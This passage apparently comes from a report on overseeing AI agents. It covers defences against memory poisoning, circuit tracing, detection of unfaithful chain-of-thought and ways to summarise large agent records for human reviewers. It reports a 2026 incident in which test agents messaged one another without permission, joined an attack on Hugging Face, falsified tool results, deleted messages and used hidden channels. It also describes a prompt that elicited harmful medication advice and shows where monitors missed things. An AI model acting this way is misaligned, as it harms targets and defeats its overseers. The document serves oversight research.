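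In live tests, the researchers set DriftGuard's threshold separately for each benchmark. Across three benchmarks and three kinds of contamination, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 20–77 per cent to 3–6 per cent, and the agents completed more of their legitimate tasks. False alarms may do little damage if the rewriting preserves what is useful in a harmless entry. But when the researchers lowered the threshold so far that DriftGuard rewrote nearly everything, the agents completed far fewer tasks.

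DriftGuard added an average of 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens to each task, while the fastest competing defence added 6.19 seconds and 2,603 tokens. Repeating the decisions directly took about 20 times as long as DriftGuard. These figures exclude the resources used to create the training data.

The model was much less accurate without a record of what the agent had already done. Its score on AgentPoison for ranking harmful entries above harmless ones fell from 0.61 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect. This makes sense if the same entry can be harmful in one situation and useful in another, as the note giving 4417 was before and after June.

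It is less clear whether DriftGuard would have caught that note. Its training changes one entry at a time, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this misses interactions between entries. The benchmarks also focus on adversarial memories, whereas the merchant's note was an honest record that had become outdated. The rewriting model is instructed to keep harmless facts, and an ordinary account number could easily look like one.

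### What a person adds

Tan et al., Pan et al. and Leong all tested algorithms on cases with known answers. Their main experiments don't measure whether a person shown a ranked list of entries would delete the right one. The argument for involving a person is based on factors that the scores don't measure.

A high influence score doesn't mean that an entry is wrong. In April, the note giving 4417 would have strongly influenced a correct payment. To confirm the error in September, someone has to compare the note with the register or ask the merchant. Entry B needs a different judgement, because the rule was sensible in March and nobody withdrew it. A manager who knows why the clerk gave the instruction can limit it to that period and check which other suppliers it affected.

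Someone also has to deal with anything the system made from the bad entry. Lin and colleagues note that the entry's content can survive in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, general lessons and shared stores. In a study they describe of agents that learn reusable skills from their own work, removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. More of it came back when everything derived from those skills was also removed, but not all.

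A forward provenance query can find these descendants if the system recorded them, but deleting them all may destroy useful information. Lin and colleagues report results for LinEra, which erases every entry derived from a deleted source. When each summary covered a whole session, forgetting 1 per cent of the conversation erased 73.0 per cent of the derived entries, and the score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When each summary covered only four turns, the system lost 3.8 per cent of the entries and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A person could avoid some of this loss by correcting one sentence in a long summary instead of deleting the whole summary.

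The manager should then test the repair, because an entry that no longer appears in a search may still be stored elsewhere. The manager can ask the assistant for the account number directly, ask again in different words, and give it a new invoice from the merchant. Lin and colleagues also describe a benchmark that compares an agent after deletion with one that never had the information, which helps distinguish what is still in memory from what the agent could have guessed or found elsewhere.

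Restoring an earlier state of the assistant's memory is useful when contamination began at a known time. It would not fix the merchant's account, because snapshots from before February have no account number and all later ones have 4417 instead of 9032. A full restoration would also discard correct entries saved after the snapshot. Lin and colleagues require current deletions and access rules to apply to a restored state.

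Selective repair keeps later work that didn't depend on the faulty entry and recomputes the steps that did. In one system the survey describes, this improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, but some faults returned. Neither method brings back the money already sent to the old account.

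## Reading a graph of the model's internal computation

Rerunning the September payment without the saved note shows whether the note mattered, but not what the model did with it. Circuit tracing is a way to examine that step by producing an attribution graph, which ends at a single output token and whose edges measure how much each feature contributed to the next. Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains it and tests it mainly on a small 18-layer model, and a companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

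Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that computes these graphs, draws them in a browser and lets the user set any feature to a new value to see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts the interactive version. The tools work only on models whose weights are available, so a company that rents a closed model from a provider can't use them to trace its own assistant.

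### Building the graph

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position. Both parts read from a running list of numbers called the residual stream and add their results to it. Individual MLP neurons make poor graph nodes because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

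Circuit tracing therefore starts by training a substitute for the MLPs, called a transcoder. It learns to produce the same output as the MLP while using only a few active features at a time, and many of these features turn out to have a recognisable meaning. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

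$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The transcoder learns the weight matrices $W$. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training penalises errors in the estimate and the use of many features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, and an average of 88 are active on each token.

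Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. On a set of prompts chosen to leave out easy predictions, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular output, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They add error nodes that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the model's activations, keeping both at their values from the original run.

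The researchers construct the corrected version to reproduce the original model's output exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach that output in the same way.

Once these parts are frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation multiplied by an effective weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

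An edge's weight is the sum of the effects along all direct routes from the source to the target, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. Effects that pass through another feature appear as separate edges.

### A worked example: the capital of the state containing Dallas

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". A model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first recall Texas and then the capital of Texas. Suppose that a feature for saying "Austin" receives these invented inputs:

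| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge into "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Dallas feature | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.8 |
| Total input | | | 4.0 |

Texas supplies 60 per cent of the input, which suggests that the model relied mainly on the two-step route. The direct edge from Dallas, a shortcut, supplies 20 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent comes from computation that the transcoder didn't capture, so the graph doesn't explain it.

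Dallas matters more than its direct edge suggests, because it also activates Texas. Suppose the Texas feature gets 2.4 of its 3.0 from Dallas and 0.6 from a feature for the word "state". To measure influence along all paths, the program scales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1 and puts these shares in a matrix *A*. It then adds up paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

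In the example, Dallas has a direct share of 0.2 and an indirect share of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so its total influence is 0.68. Total influence is 0.6 for Texas, 0.2 for the error node and 0.12 for "state".

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the program prunes it by removing the nodes and edges that influence the output least. Ameisen and colleagues can usually remove nine in ten nodes while explaining about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. In one graph, the default setting left 55 nodes, and a stricter setting left 27 but explained noticeably less.

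The reader then has to work out what each remaining feature represents. Clicking a feature's node shows text passages that activate it and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Several features often play the same role, so the reader groups them into a supernode. For example, in a prompt that asks for the acronym of a "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the first letter of "digital" matters here, so Ameisen and colleagues show the three features as one supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

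### Testing a graph by changing the model

A finished graph can be used to predict what would happen if part of the computation changed. If the Texas feature in the example went from 3.0 to 0, its edge would disappear and the input to "say Austin" would fall from 4.0 to 1.6. Ameisen and colleagues usually make a larger change by reversing a feature's sign. A Texas value of −3.0 would contribute −2.4, which would bring the total to −0.8 and turn "say Austin" off.

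The researchers have to make the same change in the original model, because the edges describe only the corrected replacement. The calculation holds the 0.8 from the error node constant, but part of it may depend on Texas in ways nobody has identified. A drop in the input to about 1.6 would support the graph. If the input stayed at 3.5, the model would have another route to Austin that the graph had missed or underestimated.

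Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this in *ADAG* on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Their graphs use the MLP's own neurons instead of transcoder features. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Silencing a group of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Silencing a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 per cent, as if it had stopped after the first step. Both results fit the two-step account, but "Austin" was still the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, so that group can't be the only route to it.

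Ameisen and colleagues also got mixed results when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the graph works out the last digit, while others estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is still about the right size and has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

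Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. That makes the graphs a reasonable guide to which features to test. They are less reliable across many layers. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably with each further layer.

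Some design choices in these tests make success more likely. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. They typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. They also freeze the attention patterns during the test, so they can't see whether the change would make the model attend to something else.

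A feature that contributes heavily to an output may not be enough to produce it. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by holding the three, five or ten strongest contributors from each graph at fixed values while altering the prompt, for instance by adding a neutral opening. The output stayed the same in only 31 to 50 per cent of cases. The paper's own method searches for a small set of features that keeps the output the same, and it succeeded about 92 per cent of the time, with an average of 1.5 features per output on one task. However, it holds those features at 6.5 times their highest recorded activation. Amplifying features this strongly can force an output, which is useful for control, but it doesn't establish that the same features normally produce that output.

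### Automating the labels

An experienced researcher needs one to two hours to read a graph by hand. That is reasonable for a research paper but impractical for reviewing thousands of outputs, so several groups have tried to automate the grouping and labelling.

The simplest approach is to have a language model describe and group the graph's features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use GPT-5 mini to describe each feature based on five passages that activate it and the tokens it affects. GPT-5 mini then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups, adds the remaining features in batches, and then merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

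A feature's role can be hard to identify from its behaviour on one prompt. In the Dallas prompt, one feature is active on the word "is" and looks like a detector for that word. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) checks such guesses with a few extra prompts about the same concepts. The feature was active on "is", "as" and "the" in these prompts, always just before the word "capital", so the paper labels it a feature for saying "capital". Fixed rules turn each pattern of responses into a label, so a reviewer can look up which rule produced a given label.

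Arora and colleagues found that eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers, so their system, ADAG, doesn't rely on the words near a neuron's strongest activation. Instead, it measures how much each prompt token contributed to a neuron and how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models describe the groups.

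#### How good are the labels?

Patel and colleagues tested their pipeline on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It produced a group for the correct state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained relevant features that the pipeline failed to group, and in the third, the graph contained no relevant features. Silencing the groups made the right answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, so the groups affected the answer. Unlike the researchers, though, a reviewer of the September payment wouldn't know which intermediate step to look for.

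They also compared the pipeline's groups with human ones for 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It was right 67 per cent of the time for human groups and 81 to 83 per cent for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the pipeline, which tends to group features with similar descriptions. In a second test, the language model had to pick out passages of text that activated the group, and it scored about 82 per cent for both human and automatic groups.

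In a harder test, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer given by Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They suppressed the groups for one state, city and capital and amplified those for another, then checked whether the answer changed to the second capital. With Dallas as the target, their automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states and the human groups for 38. The two conditions differed only in the groups for Dallas, because no human had labelled the graphs for the other states.

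The next table shows the percentage of successful swaps for four types of question, compared with random features and with the most influential features in the graph.

| Question | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
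| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The labels clearly contain information that is missing from the influence scores. However, each labelled swap counts as a success if any of seven combinations of groups works, after a search for the right strength, so the figures are higher than one fixed procedure would achieve. The random features did badly even with the same advantage. Birardi and Paulo developed the method on state capitals, and it scored much lower on paintings, which is a reason not to assume that it would work for supplier payments.

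#### When a label points the wrong way

ADAG's most practical test uses a prompt that leads Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains that the assistant's earlier advice was ridiculous, mentions five leftover pills and says there is no time to check which to take. In one reply, the model recommended taking all five. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups and generated 50 replies after silencing or doubling each group. With no group altered, 28 per cent of the replies were harmful.

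| Label that ADAG gave the group | Harmful replies, group silenced | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

The top two rows are useful. The first group responds to the word "pills" and seems to suppress harmful advice, as its label suggests. The second responds to "ridiculous", which indicates that the user's complaint helps the prompt succeed. An operator could therefore test other prompts that insult the assistant's earlier advice.

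The third and fourth labels would mislead an operator. Silencing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful replies and silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what the labels suggest. With 50 replies per test, differences of a few points could be chance, but these are much larger. Arora and colleagues call the last group "medical pronouns" elsewhere in the paper and think its real role is in following instructions generally.

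ADAG also scores its descriptions by having another model predict a group's behaviour from the description alone. For the Dallas circuit, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was about 0.78 for a human expert's descriptions of inputs and 0.77 for the language model's. For descriptions of effects on the output, it was 0.65 for the human's and 0.81 for the language model's. The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the researchers kept the best of the language model's 20 attempts at each description.

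People make labelling mistakes too. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition features against every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and found many errors. They had labelled one feature as detecting sums ending in 5, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse for subjects such as refusals, where nobody can list all the possible inputs.

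### Screening a thousand graphs

If labels cost a few cents, a program can screen many graphs and pass on only those that seem worth a person's time. Patel and colleagues tried this with 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia. Their pipeline labelled the graph for the next word of each passage, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting the graph was. The team then reviewed ten graphs by hand and considered two of them interesting.

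In one example, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the passage hadn't mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The model may have been planning to name a river before it wrote "Fork". In the other example, the model had to complete the name of an Academy Award, and the graph contained separate groups for animation, documentaries and other categories.

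Labelling 1,000 graphs costs about $50 at 5 cents each, while doing it by hand would take at least 1,000 hours. Screening is therefore affordable, but the trial doesn't show that it finds what an overseer needs. The researchers don't describe reviewing the 990 graphs that the program filtered out, so the number of interesting graphs it missed is unknown. GPT-5.4 also screened for interesting computation, which is different from divergence. A divergence such as an assistant copying an old account number might produce a dull graph.

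### Comparing the computation with the written reasoning

Attribution graphs could also help detect unfaithful reasoning, since they offer evidence about the computation that is separate from the model's own account. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a detector that compares the two. It evaluates the reasoning as a whole and doesn't identify which step is unfaithful.

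Tracing every token of a long argument would take too much memory, so the detector picks a few from each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what came next. It builds a small attribution graph for each sentence from these tokens, and a neural network compresses each graph into a list of numbers. The detector also averages the model's activations at layer 15 over each sentence, which gives a second list.

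The detector then draws two graphs of the whole argument, one from each set of lists. In both, the nodes are sentences, and edges connect each sentence to the next and to later ones with similar content. The score is the distance between the two graphs under the best matching of their sentences. Roughly:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times (\text{difference in edges}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{difference in sentence content})$$

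The weight α is 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the dataset. A score above a threshold marks the reasoning as unfaithful. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning. The third column shows results for a language model that judges the text against written criteria. The fourth shows the best of five methods that alter the question, or alter or shorten the reasoning, to test whether the answer changes. The fifth shows CRV, an earlier detector that traces every token.

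| Type of question | CIE-Scorer | Language-model judge | Best alteration test | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | 52.9 | 57.5 | out of memory |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0 | 61.1 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| Algebra | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.4 | 63.0 |
| Biology | 78.0 | 70.2 | 46.4 | out of memory |

CIE-Scorer has the highest accuracy in every row, leading the best alternative by 3.3 to 11.5 points. Shen and colleagues report a 5.4-point lead on algebra in their text, but their table supports only 3.3. Some of the alternatives are weak. The 46.4 per cent in the last row is worse than always giving the more common verdict, which would be right in at least half of the cases.

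For the logic questions, the paper also reports an F1 score of 60.8 per cent, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct flags}}{2 \times \text{correct flags} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

Together with the accuracy of 69 per cent, this means that for every 100 arguments, the detector correctly flags about 24 and makes 31 mistakes. That isn't good enough for automatic rejection, though it might help a reviewer decide what to read first.

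The bigger difficulty is that the labels used to score the detector may be wrong. Nobody can directly observe whether an argument is faithful, so people labelled the examples using visible signs, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance. An argument that reads well but misdescribes the computation could be labelled "faithful", and the detector would be marked wrong for flagging it, even though internal evidence should be best at revealing this kind of unfaithfulness.

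The comparison is also uneven because CIE-Scorer learns from labelled examples, while the judge and the alteration tests don't. It is trained to give faithful arguments small distances and unfaithful ones large distances, so its score is partly a learned classification and not a direct measurement of disagreement. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the same labels with only the layer-15 activations. The paper's variants all keep some form of the circuit graphs, so the results don't show how much the graphs add.

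The detector worked fairly well on some new subjects. After training on common misconceptions, it achieved about 90 per cent of the F1 score on logic that it got when trained on logic itself. For most transfers to or from algebra, it achieved less than half the score it got when trained on the target subject. A company that wanted to check rationales for payments would probably need to label its own examples, and the hard part would be deciding which rationales were faithful.

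### What a graph of the September payment would miss

The supplier payment shows the most serious gap in the method, which is that it doesn't explain attention. The model had both 4417 and 9032 in its prompt and copied one of them. Ameisen and colleagues describe a simpler case of copying, in which a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt", and the model writes "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the method freezes the attention patterns.

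A graph of the payment would probably have the same problem. It might contain a strong path from the 4417 in the note to the 4417 in the payment and a weak one from the register's 9032. The manager would learn that the model copied the number from the note, which the matching digits already suggest. The graph wouldn't show why the model attended to the note instead of the register.

The graphs have a similar gap for multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it answered "B" because of features on option B, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers needed a separate investigation to find features that mark the correct option. They say the missing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

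Error nodes cause problems in a different set of cases. The largest transcoders have an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the error can be much higher on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Attackers often write strange text on purpose, so the graphs may be least informative for some of the prompts overseers most want to understand.

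The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a reviewer needs to know why the declining features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". In the supplier case, a feature for conflicting sources might have stayed off when it should have stopped the payment. The manager could look for such a feature by comparing the September prompt with a version that states the conflict explicitly.

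Making a graph easier to read can also make it less accurate. On a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven features for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder combined them into features at the first layer, which made the graph much simpler. But the longer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across layers, which the simpler graph left out. If the original model also works that way, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

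Each graph explains how the model produced one token on one prompt. The features are also connected by fixed weights that are the same for all prompts, and these could in principle give a general map of the model. But many of the largest weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. The researchers got clear general results for addition, where they could restrict the map to relevant features, but they found most other connections hard to understand.

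This limit makes long runs expensive. If the assistant wrote 2,000 tokens in September, a complete set would contain 2,000 graphs, and labelling them at Patel and colleagues' prices would cost between $100 and $1,200 before anyone read them. CRV also ran out of memory on two of the four types of question, on a processor with 80 gigabytes. CIE-Scorer reduced peak memory by about half by analysing only selected tokens, but it can miss computation on the tokens it skips.

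A manager with access to the model's weights would do better to trace a single token. The manager could first use the reruns from the previous section to check that the note made a difference, then make one graph for the first digit of the account number, where 4417 and 9032 differ, and another for the same prompt without the note. Differences between the two graphs would suggest features to test, although the graphs might still not show why the model chose that digit, because their attention is frozen.

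### Evidence from human readers

None of these papers tests whether people who use attribution graphs detect divergence more often than people who don't. Human readers instead label reference graphs, write descriptions for comparison with a language model's, and inspect the few graphs that a screening program selects. Ameisen and colleagues don't measure whether their groupings make sense; they leave readers to judge. A program can use a high-scoring label to make predictions, but that label may not help a reviewer decide whether to stop a payment.

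These graphs may also do harm. In the Graphionale experiment, a graph made people perform worse on visual puzzles, possibly because they couldn't easily check its boxes against the problem. A box labelled "medication safety deflection" is even harder to check, since the only good test is to change the model and see what happens. A reader who can't run that test has to trust the label, and the pills example shows that this can lead to the wrong intervention. For now, these graphs suit specialists who use them as a source of hypotheses and have the access and time to test those hypotheses.

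## Choosing what a person sees when the record is too large

A specialist can test one attribution graph at a time, but some records are too large for anyone to read in any form. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks began exchanging messages without permission, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains in detail how they chose what to read.

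### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and they posted over 70,000 messages and files. The storage area behind the board held about 20 million files and folders. The agents began their messages with "zz", so the investigators could narrow these to 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of larger files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

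They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, often many millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading full time would need more than thirty years to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they relied on searches, samples and other AI models, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for keywords linked to the intrusion. To check how much these covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had a model look for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the model found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant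 activity.

It then applied a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts of runs that mentioned the board's address. In a new random sample of 100 messages, a model traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to an agent that had apparently written them.

The wider set also showed that "PHASEONE" in the messages, which the investigators had thought was a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work on the board.

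To search the full set, the investigators ran twelve sweeps with GPT-5.6 Sol. In each, the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents built on the same model then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators read selected passages themselves.

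The results depended on how the investigators framed each sweep. A sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified tool-call results in their own transcripts. A later sweep for tampering led them to at least 96 such transcripts but still missed some. A sweep for hidden communication missed a channel that a sweep for deleted messages revealed. The investigators had no time to read much of the final analysis for three of the twelve sweeps.

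### How large a graph can people read?

The investigators could instead have drawn the whole board as a graph, with a node for each agent and an edge between any two that exchanged messages. Whether anyone could read the drawing depends on its size, its density (the share of possible edges that exist) and what the reader wants to find out.

*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) compared node-link diagrams with matrices, which are grids with a row and a column for every node and a filled cell marking an edge. The study used random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes at three densities. Participants did seven tasks, such as finding the most connected node, a common neighbour of two nodes or a path between them. Node-link diagrams worked well for small, sparse graphs. Above twenty nodes, people did better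 with matrices on most tasks, but they still found paths better with node-link diagrams.

Part of the supplier payment's history shows why paths are hard to follow in a matrix:

```
              save_note   note   model_call   payment
email             ■
save_note                   ■
note                                 ■
model_call                                       ■
```

To get from the email to the payment, the reader finds the filled cell in the email's row, reads the column heading, looks for the row with the same name and starts again. This path takes four such searches. In a node-link diagram, the reader follows a line straight to the next node, which is the saving in search that Larkin and Simon described.

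A node-link diagram loses this advantage when it has too many lines. Twenty nodes can have at most 190 edges between them, 100 nodes can have 4,950, and 1,200 can have 719,400. As edges accumulate, they cross and overlap until the reader can't tell where each one ends. A matrix reserves a cell for every possible edge, so a new edge never covers an old one. A reader can check whether two agents exchanged messages by looking at a single cell, however crowded the rest of the grid is.

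Twenty nodes is not a fixed limit, though. *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, 2017) reports an online study in which 557 people answered questions about a network of 258 cooking ingredients. Its 1,090 edges joined ingredients that often appear in the same recipes. People were more accurate with the node-link diagram on five tasks about connections and with the matrix on two. The two formats gave similar results when participants had to remember what they had seen and on most questions about groups.

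Node-link diagrams may have done better here because the network was sparse, with about four edges per node. Zooming in and dragging overlapping nodes apart may also have helped participants. Okoe and colleagues tested only one network, so they can't separate these explanations.

Design choices make such experiments hard to compare. Sansen, Bourqui and colleagues warn in *Edge Visual Encodings in Matrix-Based Diagrams* that the layout of a diagram and the order of a matrix's rows can each affect the result. Ghoniem and colleagues ordered their rows alphabetically, while Okoe and colleagues ordered theirs to bring clusters together. Grouping the clusters should have helped the matrix, so row order is unlikely to explain why it did worse in the later study.

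Matrices did better in other comparisons. *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues, 2022) found them the most reliable format across several tasks on networks of 20 and 50 nodes. Bipartite layouts, which place nodes in two parallel columns, showed the overall structure well. In *Matrices or node-link diagrams*, experiments with models of engineering products also agreed with earlier comparisons.

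This suggests that overseers should choose a format based on the question they want to answer. A node-link diagram suits tracing what led to an action, because that is a path-finding task, and the average programming run in Graphectory Viewer was sparse enough for one, with about 35 nodes and 50 edges. A graph of the message board would have more than four times as many nodes as the ingredient network, too many to read as a node-link diagram. A matrix would suit questions about who contacted whom, but its 1.44 million cells would not fit legibly on a screen either. The reviewer needs a smaller graph, so a person or a program has to decide what to leave out.

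### A decisive rule with two connections

One decision in the supplier case depended on a rule that a clerk gave the assistant in March, which was to follow a saved note if it disagreed with the supplier register. Suppose the company's memory has grown to 3,000 nodes. The rule has only two connections, one to the clerk's message and one to the September model call. The register has hundreds, because the assistant consults it for nearly every payment.

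Cognee's viewer illustrates how a common way of shrinking a graph would treat this rule. By default, it starts from a few well-connected nodes, adds everything within two steps of them and stops at 500 nodes. It fills the view in order of distance, with the starting nodes first. Suppose it picks ten starting nodes, including the register, and they have 900 different neighbours:

| Node | Connections | Steps from a starting node | In the 500-node view? |
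|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier register | 410 | 0 | Yes |
| September model call | 6 | 1 | Perhaps |
| Clerk's rule | 2 | 2 | No |

The ten starting nodes leave 490 places for 900 neighbours, so the view is full before it reaches anything two steps away. The September model call might appear, but the clerk's rule can't. Someone using this view to check the assistant's memory would see registers, suppliers and invoices, and would have no reason to suspect that the rule existed. Raising the limit to 3,000 would include the rule but make the drawing unreadable.

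In large stores, the selection also favors older data. To save time, the software estimates how well connected the nodes are from at most 200,000 edges, taken in the order in which the database stores them, so a recent node with many connections may stay invisible. Cognee documents this and advises users to treat the starting nodes as only "some nodes worth starting from".

Connections measure how often an item occurs alongside others, which makes them a reasonable guide to what a memory is mostly about. They are a poor guide to divergence, because a single exception can be both rare and decisive. Other ways of reducing a graph would treat the same rule differently:

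| Method | What it keeps or shows first | Effect on the clerk's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Items that meet a condition | A filter for September removes it, because it dates from March |
| Clustering | One node for each group of similar items | It disappears into "clerk's instructions (40)" |
| Progressive disclosure | An overview, with details on request | It appears if the manager opens the right group |
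| Query-centred neighbourhood | Items near a chosen starting point | It appears if the manager starts from the September model call |
| Anomaly ranking | Items that differ from the rest | It ranks high only if its content or use looks unusual |

Filtering lets the manager know what is missing. A view labelled "September only" excludes March, but a manager looking at a view of "important" items cannot tell what was left out. Clustering and progressive disclosure let the manager reach every item, but a group's label has to give the manager a reason to open it. A label such as "40 instructions, 3 of them overriding the register" would do this if the software could detect the overrides.

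A query-centred view helps only if the manager already suspects that something went wrong with the payment. Cognee can start the view from a node the user names, the results of a text search or the part of the graph behind an earlier answer. A search for the timber merchant's account would probably find the note that gives 4417 before it found the clerk's rule, because the rule doesn't mention the merchant. But the note and the rule both connect to the September model call, so the rule is two steps from the note and would appear if the view had room.

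Anomaly ranking doesn't require a reviewer to suspect anything beforehand, but its results depend on what counts as unusual. MemAudit's anomaly score, for example, measures contradictions between similar entries. The clerk's rule would score high if the memory store also contained a policy that the register takes priority, and low if that policy existed only in a staff handbook.

Researchers have tested these methods mostly as algorithms. Bhowmick and colleagues describe human interaction with graph summaries as "largely underexplored", so there is little evidence about which method helps a reviewer most. When a reviewer is investigating a known error, the most sensible default is to show the neighbourhood around the bad action. For routine checks, a clustered overview with counts is safer than a list of the best-connected nodes, because it at least covers everything in the store.

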